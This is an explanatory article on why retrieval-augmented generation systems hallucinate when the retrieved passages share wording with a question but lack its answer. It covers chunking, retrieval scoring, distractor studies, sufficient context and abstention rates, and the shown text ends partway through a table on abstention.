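# Hallucination from off-topic retrieved text in retrieval-augmented generation

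## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what happens when no stored text answers the question?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a collection of documents. A search component finds the pieces of text that best match the question, software pastes them into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, credit Patrick Lewis and colleagues with first formalising the method in 2020. Typical uses include customer support and legal research, where the answer depends on documents that are private, recent or too specialised for the model to have learned. Here, "model memory" means what a model learned in training and can state without any retrieved text. Papers call this parametric knowledge.

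The search usually returns something even when nothing in the collection answers the question. The model then has text in its prompt that looks like evidence, and it often bases a confident answer on that text. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building such systems, lists this failure first in its *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*. The retrieved passages share keywords with the question and may have high similarity scores, but they do not contain the answer. The result is a hallucination, meaning a confident answer that the retrieved text does not support as an answer to the question. The alternative is abstention, where the model replies that it cannot answer from the available text.

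In a hypothetical example, a shop sells two heaters, A and B. Its document store holds the manual for heater A but nothing about heater B. A customer asks how long the warranty on heater B lasts. In the manual for heater A, the sentence "the warranty runs for 24 months" appears under a heading that contains the product's name. Heater B's actual warranty is 12 months.

### The pipeline, step by step

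The RAG pipeline begins long before the customer asks a question, when software splits the documents into chunks. A chunk (or passage) is a piece of a document that the system stores and retrieves as a unit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, chunks are usually no more than a few hundred tokens long, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. In *ConTra*, Hou and Chen (2026) split 84 corporate filings into 45,049 chunks of about 1,000 characters each.

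One reason to split documents into chunks, given in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), is that a search index represents each stored unit with a single list of numbers, and in a long document on many themes the dominant themes obscure the specific facts. Another is that models tend to miss information far from the beginning or end of a long prompt. A small collection may not need splitting. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers that they could put all their material in the prompt if it came to less than about 200,000 tokens, or some 500 pages. The heater shop has a RAG-only system, whose answers are meant to rest on retrieved chunks alone, with no complete governing document in the prompt.

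Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers, and the system stores these vectors. The embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When the customer asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too.

The retriever, the component that scores chunks against the question, now compares the vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *c*,

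$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how alike the texts are, as the embedding model represents them. Retrieval works because a question is often similar to its answer, but a question is often also similar to the answer to a different question.

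The retriever then sorts the chunks by score and passes on the top *k* chunks, where the developer sets *k* in advance. Suppose each vector had only three numbers, the shop's store had only three chunks, and the question about heater B became the vector (3, 2, 0).

| Chunk in the store | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The warranty runs for 24 months." | (3, 1, 0) | 0.96 |
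| "Rinse the heater's filter once a month." | (1, 3, 0) | 0.79 |
| "The staff canteen opens at eight." | (0, 1, 4) | 0.13 |

For the warranty chunk, the top of the fraction is 3×3 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 11, the bottom is √13 × √10, or about 11.40, and the quotient is 0.96. With *k* = 2, the retriever returns the warranty chunk and the filter chunk. If we delete the warranty chunk from the store, the retriever still returns two chunks, but one is now about the canteen. This happens because a top-*k* search only ranks chunks against one another, so it returns *k* results whenever the store holds at least *k* chunks.

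Commercial search services work the same way. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* states that a vector query always returns *k* results, even for nonsensical or off-topic queries, and that *k* defaults to 50. Traditional keyword search can return nothing if the index does not contain the term. In the sample response to a query about which of Microsoft's cloud services support full text search, the company's search service comes first with a score of 0.800, followed by a monitoring tool at 0.789 and a media service at 0.787. Developers can set a minimum score, but with gaps this small it is not obvious what that score should be.

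Many systems run a keyword search alongside the vector search and merge the two lists. The usual keyword method is BM25, which scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This helps with exact identifiers. Anthropic gives the example of a query for "Error code TS-999", where an embedding model might find text about error codes in general but miss the text about that specific code. BM25 would not help the heater shop, because the word "warranty" appears in both the question and the wrong manual.

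Some systems then use a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's results before they reach the language model. The embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately, whereas a typical reranker processes them together, so each word of one can affect how the model weighs each word of the other. This takes too much computation to do for a whole collection, so Maharjan and Yadav retrieve 10 chunks and keep the best 3 after reranking, while Anthropic retrieved 150 and kept 20. A reranker can only reorder what the retriever has found. If all 10 chunks are useless, the 3 ranked highest still go to the language model unless the developer has added a cut-off.

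Finally, software builds the prompt and the language model generates the answer. In the basic version that Maharjan and Yadav describe, the prompt contains the top three chunks under an instruction not to use outside knowledge. For the heater question, it would contain that instruction, the customer's question, the sentence about 24 months and any other retrieved text. The answer should be a length of time, and 24 months is the only candidate in the prompt. No component has checked that the product in the question is the product in the manual.

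### How a chunk loses its subject

A careful clerk would look at the top of the page, see that the manual belongs to heater A, and tell the customer so. The model cannot do this if the chunk boundary fell between the heading and the warranty sentence, because it receives "the warranty runs for 24 months" without anything that identifies the heater.

Splitting documents into chunks commonly separates a passage from the context needed to identify its subject. Hou and Chen describe a financial table that depends on a preceding heading for its company and year. If the heading lands in another chunk, the search may return a similar table for the wrong company, and a reranker that reads only the table can't correct the mistake. Anthropic gives a one-sentence example, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which names neither the company nor the quarter.

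Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage*, built a benchmark called ConTEB to measure how much this matters for search. One of its test sets, Insurance, consists of statistical reports on European Union countries. The country's name often appears only in a section header, according to *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025). Conti and colleagues scored each search method from 0 to 100 by how high it ranked the gold passage, the passage known to contain the correct answer, in its first ten results. BM25 scored 0.0, and two embedding models that processed each chunk in isolation scored 12.4 and 16.1. The score rose to 100 with Anthropic's method, in which a language model first reads the whole document and writes a short introduction for each chunk.

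That gap is about as large as such a gap can be, and the test's design favors a large one. Insurance has only 120 questions about one document of 60 chunks, and its makers wrote the questions to be ambiguous to anyone who does not know the document's structure. On a set of medical questions about COVID-19, where the chunks contain the distinctive technical terms, the same introductions made almost no difference (60.7 with them, 61.7 without). So the harm from a lost heading depends on how much of the chunk's meaning was in the heading, which may be nearly all of it for product manuals, contracts and company accounts.

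Hou and Chen then measured the harm to the retriever and the reranker separately. Using the ConTEB collections, they retrieved 15 candidates per question and varied which component received the introductions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final ranking scored 0.648 when neither component received them, 0.692 when only the retriever did, 0.694 when only the reranker did, and 0.759 when both did. Omitting the introductions therefore harms both the initial search for candidates and their reranking.

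Missing context may also make it harder to judge whether a retrieved chunk answers the question. In *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, Yang (2026) used a company-style knowledge base in which different documents had sections with identical names, so a query about one document retrieved fragments of another. Yang restored the chain of titles above each chunk to the start of its text. Two language models then judged whether the retrieved chunks answered 1,600 test questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.45 with the titles and 0.04 without them, under identical instructions. A model writing a reply from the chunks without titles has no more context than the judges had. The data are private and come from a single collection, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but a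 drop this large is hard to explain as noise.

With the heading restored, the model could detect that the chunk is about heater A, not heater B. The shop still wouldn't have heater B's warranty, so that chunk might well still come first as the best match in the store.

### Kinds of unhelpful text

An off-topic chunk is a retrieved chunk that does not help answer the question, even if its wording resembles the question's. The term covers very different kinds of chunks.

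Some off-topic text is unrelated to the question, like the canteen's opening hours. It gets into the prompt because the retriever always returns *k* passages, and it contains nothing that resembles an answer.

Other text is related to the question but lacks the answer. For example, "Keep your receipt in case you need to claim under the warranty" is on the subject of the customer's question but doesn't give the length of the warranty. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how irrelevant passages lead models to wrong answers, defines a "related topic" category of this kind. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, its example gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, which was August 1, 1843.

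The categories overlap in that example, because the sentence does contain a birth date, but for the wrong Lincoln. Text about the wrong entity, date or place deserves separate treatment because it gives a complete, well-formed answer to a closely related question. Examples include the 24-month sentence, and last year's report when the user wants this year's. *CounterRefine* (2026) tested a system that drafts an answer and then searches again to check it. In most of the cases where the second search did harm, it found evidence about a nearby relation, milestone or date, and the system used that evidence to replace a correct answer. A chunk that resembles the question closely enough to draw a wrong answer from the model is called a distractor, and text about the wrong entity can easily become one.

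Retrieving text from the wrong document can also be very common. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which tend to share most of their wording and differ in names and dates. Over 95% of the retrieved chunks came from a document other than the one containing the answer. One query was whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information, and the standard pipeline returned the title line of ROI Corporation's agreement. When the researchers put a one-sentence summary of the source document in front of every chunk, the search found the right clause in the Evelozcity agreement. Across their four legal collections, such summaries roughly halved the rate of wrong documents.

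Near-identical contracts are a hard case, and retrieval will work better on other collections. But the right agreement was in the store every time, so the search had a chance of finding it. The heater shop has no document that answers the question, so every chunk the search returns is from the wrong document.

Text that an attacker plants to mislead the system, such as the true but off-target facts in *Lazy Grounding* (2026), is a different problem.

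### When is the retrieved text enough?

"Relevant" is too loose a word for deciding whether a model should answer, since people use it for anything from a passage on the right subject to one that contains the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Sufficient Context*. A question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. "Plausible" means, among other things, that the answer is of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory fails the test.

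In their main example, the question is where a man called Bob was born, and the text states that his mother was born in New York. This is insufficient, because people are not always born where their mothers were. If the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context becomes sufficient. The reader may combine facts in the text but may not invent a link between them.

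A second example is closer to the heater problem. Someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the text reads "Ali lives in Paris". That is insufficient, since there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Another sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that Ali lives in France.

By this standard the shop's retrieved text is insufficient. The chunk is plainly about another product when its heading is included. Without the heading it is ambiguous, like the sentence about Paris, because it could refer to either heater. The bare chunk is harder to label, because a person or model who sees only the question about heater B and the words "the warranty runs for 24 months" may well assume that the two belong together and find 24 months plausible.

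The definition does not require anyone to know the true answer, so it can be used in a live system, where the true answer is unknown. It also means that context can be sufficient and wrong, as Joren and colleagues acknowledge. If the store held an outdated leaflet giving heater B a 24-month warranty, the context would be sufficient, but the customer would still get the wrong period. Insufficient context does not guarantee a wrong answer either, since models often answer without sufficient context and may already know the fact or guess well.

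### Groundedness and correctness

An answer's groundedness is easy to confuse with its correctness. Groundedness, which papers also call faithfulness, is the degree to which the retrieved text supports the answer's claims. Correctness is whether the answer is true of what the user asked about, whatever the retrieved text contains. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, makes a similar distinction in its account of a study of legal research tools. A tool can describe the law wrongly, or it can describe the law correctly but cite a source that does not support the description. The study calls the second fault "misgrounded" and counts both as hallucination.

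The heater shop can produce every combination. In each cell below, the retrieved text is the sentence about 24 months.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "24 months", if the customer had asked about heater A | "24 months", for heater B |
| **Not grounded** | "12 months", for heater B, from model memory | "36 months", for heater B |

The case in the top right cell causes the trouble in practice. The answer repeats the retrieved sentence accurately, so a check that compares its wording with the chunk will pass it. Whether the answer counts as "grounded" depends on how much of the claim the checker considers. The chunk supports "the warranty runs for 24 months" but not "heater B's warranty runs for 24 months", so a stricter check on the full sentence ought to fail it. But if the chunk has lost its heading, nothing in it contradicts the answer, and the stricter check has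 to rely on the heater's name being absent.

A hallucinated answer can also be correct by luck. If heater B also had a 24-month warranty, the pipeline would have given the same reply from the same wrong manual, and the reply would have been correct. A test that scores only right and wrong answers would count this as a success. The reply would still be a hallucination in the sense used here, because the retrieved text didn't support it as an answer about heater B. The answer "12 months" from the model's memory is also a hallucination in this sense. It is correct, but nothing in the shop's documents supports it, and a staff member who looked up the source would find a different figure.

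## Which off-topic passages mislead a model most, and does a better retriever help?

The canteen's opening hours and the sentence about heater A's warranty are both off-topic for the question about heater B, but the warranty sentence is far more likely to mislead the model. Earlier work had mostly sorted irrelevant passages into related and unrelated ones, but Amiraz and colleagues found a way to measure this difference.

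### Measuring how much a passage distracts

The test gives a model one question and one irrelevant passage. The prompt tells the model to answer from the provided documents, to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if none of them contains the answer, and not to use its own knowledge. Because the passage is irrelevant, "NO-RESPONSE" is always the right reply. The distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the probability that the model replies with anything else:

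$$DE_q(p)=1-p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

The distracting effect ranges from 0, when the model is certain to abstain, to 1, when it is certain to answer. Researchers can measure it without having the model write anything, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before producing one. Amiraz and colleagues take the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" at the point where the answer would begin, and subtract it from 1. If that probability is 0.3, the distracting effect is 0.7.

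The passages must lack the answer, or a model would lose points for being right. The researchers had the correct answer to every question and used a second model to discard any passage that stated or implied it.

A high score can still have causes other than the passage, such as a model ignoring the instruction and answering from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since model memory should raise all of those scores about equally. Some models also abstain too rarely for the score to mean much. Falcon-3-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

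### Hedged claims and near misses

To see which kinds of text distract most, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write irrelevant passages of four types.

| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses the subject but lacks the answer | The birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son, for a question about Lincoln's |
| Hypothetical | Describes a different situation with a different answer | Ancient Roman couples went hunting, for a question about fifth-anniversary gifts |
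| Negation | States a wrong answer and denies it | It is a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings |
| Hedged claim | States a wrong answer as uncertain | The pyramids may have been built with an encircling embankment |

The hedged claims distracted models most on average, and the related-topic passages least. This is probably because a hedged claim puts a candidate answer of the right type into the prompt, while a related-topic passage may contain nothing that fits the question.

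One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the hedged passage, many people incorrectly believe that Willie Nelson's song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage and the gold passage, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the gold passage was instead paired with one about other Nelson songs in other films.

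The hedged passage misled larger models much less. It scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 on those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

A passage returned by a real search misled the models more. The question was when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on the American channel Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. The retrieved passage gives September 29, 2007, the date for the episodes dubbed by a different company. It scored 1.00 on all seven models, including the largest. The passage names the right programme and channel, and it doesn't indicate that another version had aired earlier. This resembles the heater shop's problem much more than an invented passage full of disclaimers does, because the sentence about 24 months is also true and lacks any warning.

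Amiraz and colleagues found that the models' scores were strongly correlated, and they argue that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage itself. The passages that distract one model most tend to distract the others most, but some models are much easier to mislead than others. The same Willie Nelson passage scored 1.00 for one model and 0.04 for another. A developer who moves to a larger model can expect fewer errors, but they will probably come from the same distracting passages.

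The researchers next tested whether a distractor does harm when the prompt also contains the answer. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and gave each model the gold passage with one other passage. A "hard" distractor scored above 0.8 and a "weak" one below 0.2. The figures are percentages of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Gold passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
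|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across all seven models. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest drop, about 6 points, even though its prompt included the correct passage. All seven models date from 2024, so current models may lose less.

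### Does random text help?

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, seemed to show that completely unrelated text could improve answers. It compared documents related to the question with documents drawn at random from Wikipedia. For a question about the color of Napoleon's horse, a passage about his wife Joséphine's horse is related, and a passage about a version of Android is random.

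Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 56.4% of questions correctly when given only the gold document. Adding one related document, with the gold document placed next to the question, reduced accuracy to 42.8%. Adding fourteen random documents instead, in the same arrangement, raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. However, random documents lowered accuracy when the gold document was far from the question.

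The paper's best-known figure, an accuracy improvement of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the gold document was not guaranteed to be included. Adding 15 random documents to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35% but an absolute gain of only 6.6 percentage points. Even nonsense sentences made of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might stop the model's attention from collapsing onto too few tokens, but they did not fully explain the effect.

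Random documents now appear to have raised accuracy in the original tests by changing the format of the replies. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and then changed the test conditions. The original prompt asked for answers of at most five tokens, the software cut every reply off after 15, and chat models received raw text without the formatting they are designed for. Under the original conditions, Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly from the gold document alone and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. Without the random documents, 73.6% of its replies were placeholders such as a row of underscores.

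Mazuryk and colleagues then used proper chat formatting, allowed 100 tokens, and removed both the length instruction and the option to decline. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold document alone and 85.1% with 14 random documents added. The other four models also did slightly worse with random text, and losses across all five models ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt wording, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from random text, but this does not justify adding random text to a prompt.

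When Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the experiment, one related document again cut Llama 2's accuracy by about 14 points. But they tested related documents only under the original conditions and tried the improved prompts only with random documents, so some of the drop may also come from the prompt. The 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured are probably a better estimate of the harm.

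Random text may do so little damage because a model can easily tell it from the evidence. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a model that judged each document before answering. The model easily distinguished the evidence from passages that belonged to other questions, but had more trouble with generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer.

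### A few near misses in a long prompt

Many systems now put far more than two passages in a prompt. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled 128,000-token prompts with one gold passage and other text. Some of the other text was hard distractors, meaning passages that BM25 returned but that lacked the answer. The rest was either random Wikipedia text or filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. They kept the prompt length fixed and raised the hard distractors' share of the other text from 0 to 100%.

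Most of the damage came early. They measured this with a drop ratio, the part of the total loss in accuracy that occurs in the first tenth of the range:

$$r=\frac{A_{0}-A_{10}}{A_{0}-A_{100}}$$

Here *r* is the drop ratio, and each *A* is the accuracy at the percentage of hard distractors in its subscript. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with filler as the other text, it was 0.58. The researchers saw the same early drop in Qwen3-Next-80B, the newest and largest model they tested, which is a reason not to assume that a recent model will be less affected by distractors. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), citing earlier work, says that distractors often matter less to recent models, but not to all of them.

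Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by the way a model distributes attention. When it generates a token, it assigns a weight to every token in the prompt, and the weights must add up to 1. Each weight depends exponentially on a raw score, so a modest difference in raw scores becomes a large difference in weight. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the attention that reaches the gold passage is approximately

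$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c},\qquad a=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_e},\quad b=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here *T<sub>d</sub>* is the number of distractor tokens, and *c* covers the question and instructions. The raw scores of filler and hard distractors fall below the gold passage's by Δ<sub>e</sub> and Δ<sub>h</sub>, respectively. Hard distractors score much closer to the gold passage than filler does, which makes *b* far larger than *a*.

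In the small group of Llama-3.1-8B's attention components that locate relevant text, hard-distractor tokens scored an average of 5.83 higher than filler tokens before softmax, so each received about *e*<sup>5.83</sup>, or 340, times the weight of a filler token. When a tenth of the distractor text is hard and the rest is filler, the hard distractors have a total weight of 0.1 × 340 = 34, against 0.9 for the filler. The hard distractors then already take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractor text, so adding more of them changes the outcome much less.

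Filtering hard distractors out of search results may therefore help little more than shortening the prompt, unless almost all of them are removed. Starting from 131,000 tokens, the researchers removed hard distractors from one set of prompts and random text from another. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained, which suggests that the gain came from shorter prompts. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at the last step, when they made up 3% of the text. In a prompt of five chunks, a single hard distractor already makes up 20% of the text, although it is uncertain how well results from such long prompts apply to short ones.

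### Better retrievers return harder distractors

Retrievers rank irrelevant passages highly when they score them as good matches, and a language model may well make the same mistake. Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting, and that adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect within the top five. The retriever and reranker together also produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other single method, including each of the four types of passage written by Claude, though another method produced a more distracting one for about 48% of questions.

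In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) always included the gold passage and changed only the source of the other passages. Three models from 2024 had more trouble with irrelevant passages from e5, the strongest retriever in the test, than with those from BM25 or a random draw. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not irrelevant passages that resembled relevant ones. In a separate test of the whole pipeline, accuracy with e5 rose at first as the researchers added passages, then fell or levelled off. With BM25, it generally kept rising or dipped only slightly.

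These results are the best support for the claim that better retrieval makes answers worse. But a test that always supplies the gold passage removes the main benefit of a good retriever, which is finding that passage more often. A fair comparison has to give the model only the passages that each retriever returns.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, using four retrieval pipelines and one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Each pipeline gave the model its top five Wikipedia passages for questions from three collections. The figures below are for passages in random order.

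| Retrieval pipeline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.0% |
| BM25 with a reranker | 59.8% |
| Embedding model | 68.4% |
| Embedding model with a reranker | 71.0% |

The better pipelines returned more distracting passages. With the embedding model, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. The best pipeline still beat the worst by 20 points because the model received the answer more often.

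The results from Amiraz and colleagues are consistent with this, although their paper emphasises the harm from distractors. Two Llama models, without extra training, answered questions from four collections using the top five passages from either the retriever or the reranker. Accuracy was higher with the reranked passages in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. So a better retriever usually helps when the store contains the answer, though harder distractors reduce the gain.

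Cuconasu and colleagues tried reordering the retrieved passages, but none of the orders was significantly better than a random one. In controlled tests, Qwen used a relevant passage best when it was at the beginning or end of the list, and a hard distractor did the most harm in the same positions. Real search results tend to have both kinds of passage near the top, so an order that favors one also favors the other.

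### Ranking scores miss part of the harm

Developers usually judge a retriever by how high it ranks relevant passages. The standard metrics treat every irrelevant passage as equally worthless, so they don't measure how much a distractor misleads the model. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave models one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. The standard metrics score the two lists identically, but Llama-3.3-70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly with the weak distractors and 83.5% with the hard ones.

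They proposed a metric that subtracts for distraction. Each passage gets a utility *u*, which is the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone. The utility counts as positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it is not. The metric, called UDCG, is

$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\left(P+\gamma N\right)$$

where *P* is the sum of the positive utilities divided by the number of passages in the list, *N* is the same for the negative utilities, and σ squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so distraction counts for a third as much as usefulness. For Llama-3.3-70B on Natural Questions, the metric's correlation with answer quality was 0.67, against 0.56 for a standard ranking metric called nDCG.

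Trappolini and colleagues also estimated how much a distraction-aware retriever could help. For each question, they selected five of 25 retrieved passages, always putting relevant ones first. They filled the remaining places with irrelevant passages, following either the retriever's own ranking or an order that put the least distracting first. Choosing the least distracting passages reduced Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. Correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, while abstentions rose from 12.1% to 16.7%. Most of the improvement came from the model abstaining where it would otherwise have been wrong. About 13% of the questions had no relevant passage among the 25, and less distracting text made it easier for the model to decline to answer those. A live system could not select passages this way, because the selection used correct relevance labels.

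### The AGORA study

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested a pipeline on the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which contains 947 laws, standards and other AI policy documents. Human researchers had divided these documents into 7,893 chunks. The 300 test questions came from articles analysing recent AI policy, so some concerned documents that were not yet in the archive.

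The retriever was ColBERTv2, which compares a question and a chunk token by token instead of reducing each to a single vector. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of it on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant chunks, using a different source of irrelevant chunks for each version. The generator was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and they also trained a version of it on people's choices between two answers.

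The extra training improved the top of the retriever's list, but the answers did not improve. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant chunk, averaged over questions, rose from 0.64 to 0.75 in the best version.

| Retriever | Generator | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original Mistral | 0.581 |
| Original | Original Mistral | 0.605 |
| Further trained | Original Mistral | 0.580 |
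| Original | Preference-trained Mistral | 0.601 |
| Further trained | Preference-trained Mistral | 0.559 |
| No web search | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Accuracy with the further-trained retriever was 2.5 points lower for one generator and 4.2 points lower for the other. On 300 questions, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of almost 3 points, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The table is good evidence that the further-trained retriever didn't help, but only weak evidence that it lowered accuracy.

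Another explanation, simpler than distractors, is that the further-trained retrievers gave the generator fewer of the relevant chunks. They had improved at the top of the list, but the generator received 20 chunks, and their top 20 contained between 48% and 51% of the relevant chunks, against 59% for the original retriever. This comparison is uncertain, because Mathur and colleagues labelled chunks for only 50 test questions, and only chunks that the original retriever had returned. They acknowledge that the second restriction gives the original an advantage.

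One question was which section of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence law, creates AI research institutes. The archive did not contain that act, so the retriever returned the acts of earlier years. Generators without preference training sometimes presented provisions from those acts as part of the 2026 act.

Another question was about the public sector's role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea, a subject on which the archive had no documents. The retriever returned texts from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator used them to describe South Korea. Policy documents from different countries share much of their vocabulary, so a question about one country matches documents about others well. The same system avoided this error in similar cases by stating that it lacked relevant documents and naming the country each text came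 from.

Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident hallucinations when documents were missing. Their examples show that such hallucinations happen, but not that the better retriever made them more common, because the study doesn't report how many questions had missing documents or each retriever's error rate on those questions. It also used a 7-billion-parameter generator, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently. GPT-5.4 was far more accurate even without web search, and a model that strong might well notice that a text from Singapore does not describe South Korea.

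### When the answer is not in the store

In the heater shop example, there is no better passage to find than heater A's warranty, so a better retriever would only rank it first more reliably. A poor retriever might return the canteen's opening hours, and the model would then probably tell the customer that it could not answer.

When no document covers a question and the prompt contains one chunk, the distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. Amiraz and colleagues found higher distracting effects for reranked passages, so a reranker should lead to more hallucinations on such questions. This is an inference, because they measured the effect on questions whose answers were in their store, after removing the relevant passages.

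So whether a better retriever helps overall depends on how many questions the store cannot answer. The following numbers are invented to show the trade-off.

| | Weaker retriever | Stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer when the store has it | 60% | 80% |
| Model is wrong when the answer is in the prompt | 10% | 12% |
| Model is wrong when the answer is not in the prompt | 40% | 50% |
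| Wrong answers to questions the store can answer | 22% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers to questions the store cannot answer | 40% | 50% |

For questions that the store can answer, the weaker retriever's error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%, and the stronger one's is 19.6%. The stronger retriever does worse on questions the store can't answer, so with these numbers it produces more wrong answers overall once those questions make up about 19% of the total. Public benchmarks rarely include that many, so a retriever can score better on them but do worse at a support desk with an incomplete set of manuals.

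A retriever that is able to return nothing can also help when the answer is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system in which the language model searches with explicit conditions on the words a passage must contain. The researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. Their system refused to answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a system that combined keyword and vector search, and it gave unsupported wrong answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 12.8%. They attribute this to the failed searches, which give the model a clearer sign that the evidence is absent. The combined search could still return related passages.

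*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a directory of public services. Recommendations of services outside the directory fell from 10.5% to 2.1%, averaged over several models, as the researchers gave the directory more structure and searched it under explicit constraints. The test did not separate requests that the directory could not meet from the rest, so part of the improvement probably comes from finding the right service more often.

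In the heater shop example, a search that required both "heater B" and "warranty" would return no chunks, so the model would have no 24-month figure to repeat. But it would also return nothing if the shop had heater B's manual and the manual identified the heater only by model number.

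## How often do models answer when the retrieved text lacks the answer?

The trade-off table above uses invented rates of 40% and 50% for how often a model answers wrongly when its prompt lacks the answer. In published tests, models answer from under 5% to over 80% of the questions they should decline, depending on the model and the test's design.

Researchers measured this before RAG existed. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, included some questions that the accompanying passage did not answer. In 2024, the RGB benchmark did the same with retrieved passages, under the name "negative rejection", according to the review of earlier work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026).

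### Abstention in 2024 models

Joren and colleagues used their definition of sufficient context to separate wrong answers given when the text was sufficient from those given when it was not. They tested three large models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and some smaller ones on three sets of questions.

| Collection | Questions | Retrieved text | Sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
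| FreshQA | 452, many with answers that change over time | Web pages that people had picked to support the answer | 77.4% |
| Musique | 500, each combining two to four facts | 20 snippets supplied with the question | 44.6% |
| HotPotQA | 500, some combining several facts | Top five Wikipedia passages from a search | About 44% |

One language model labelled each question's context as sufficient or insufficient. Another compared each reply with the reference answer and labelled it correct, abstained or hallucinated. In this study, "hallucinated" only means "wrong", so a lucky guess counts as correct.

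The models abstained less often once they had retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
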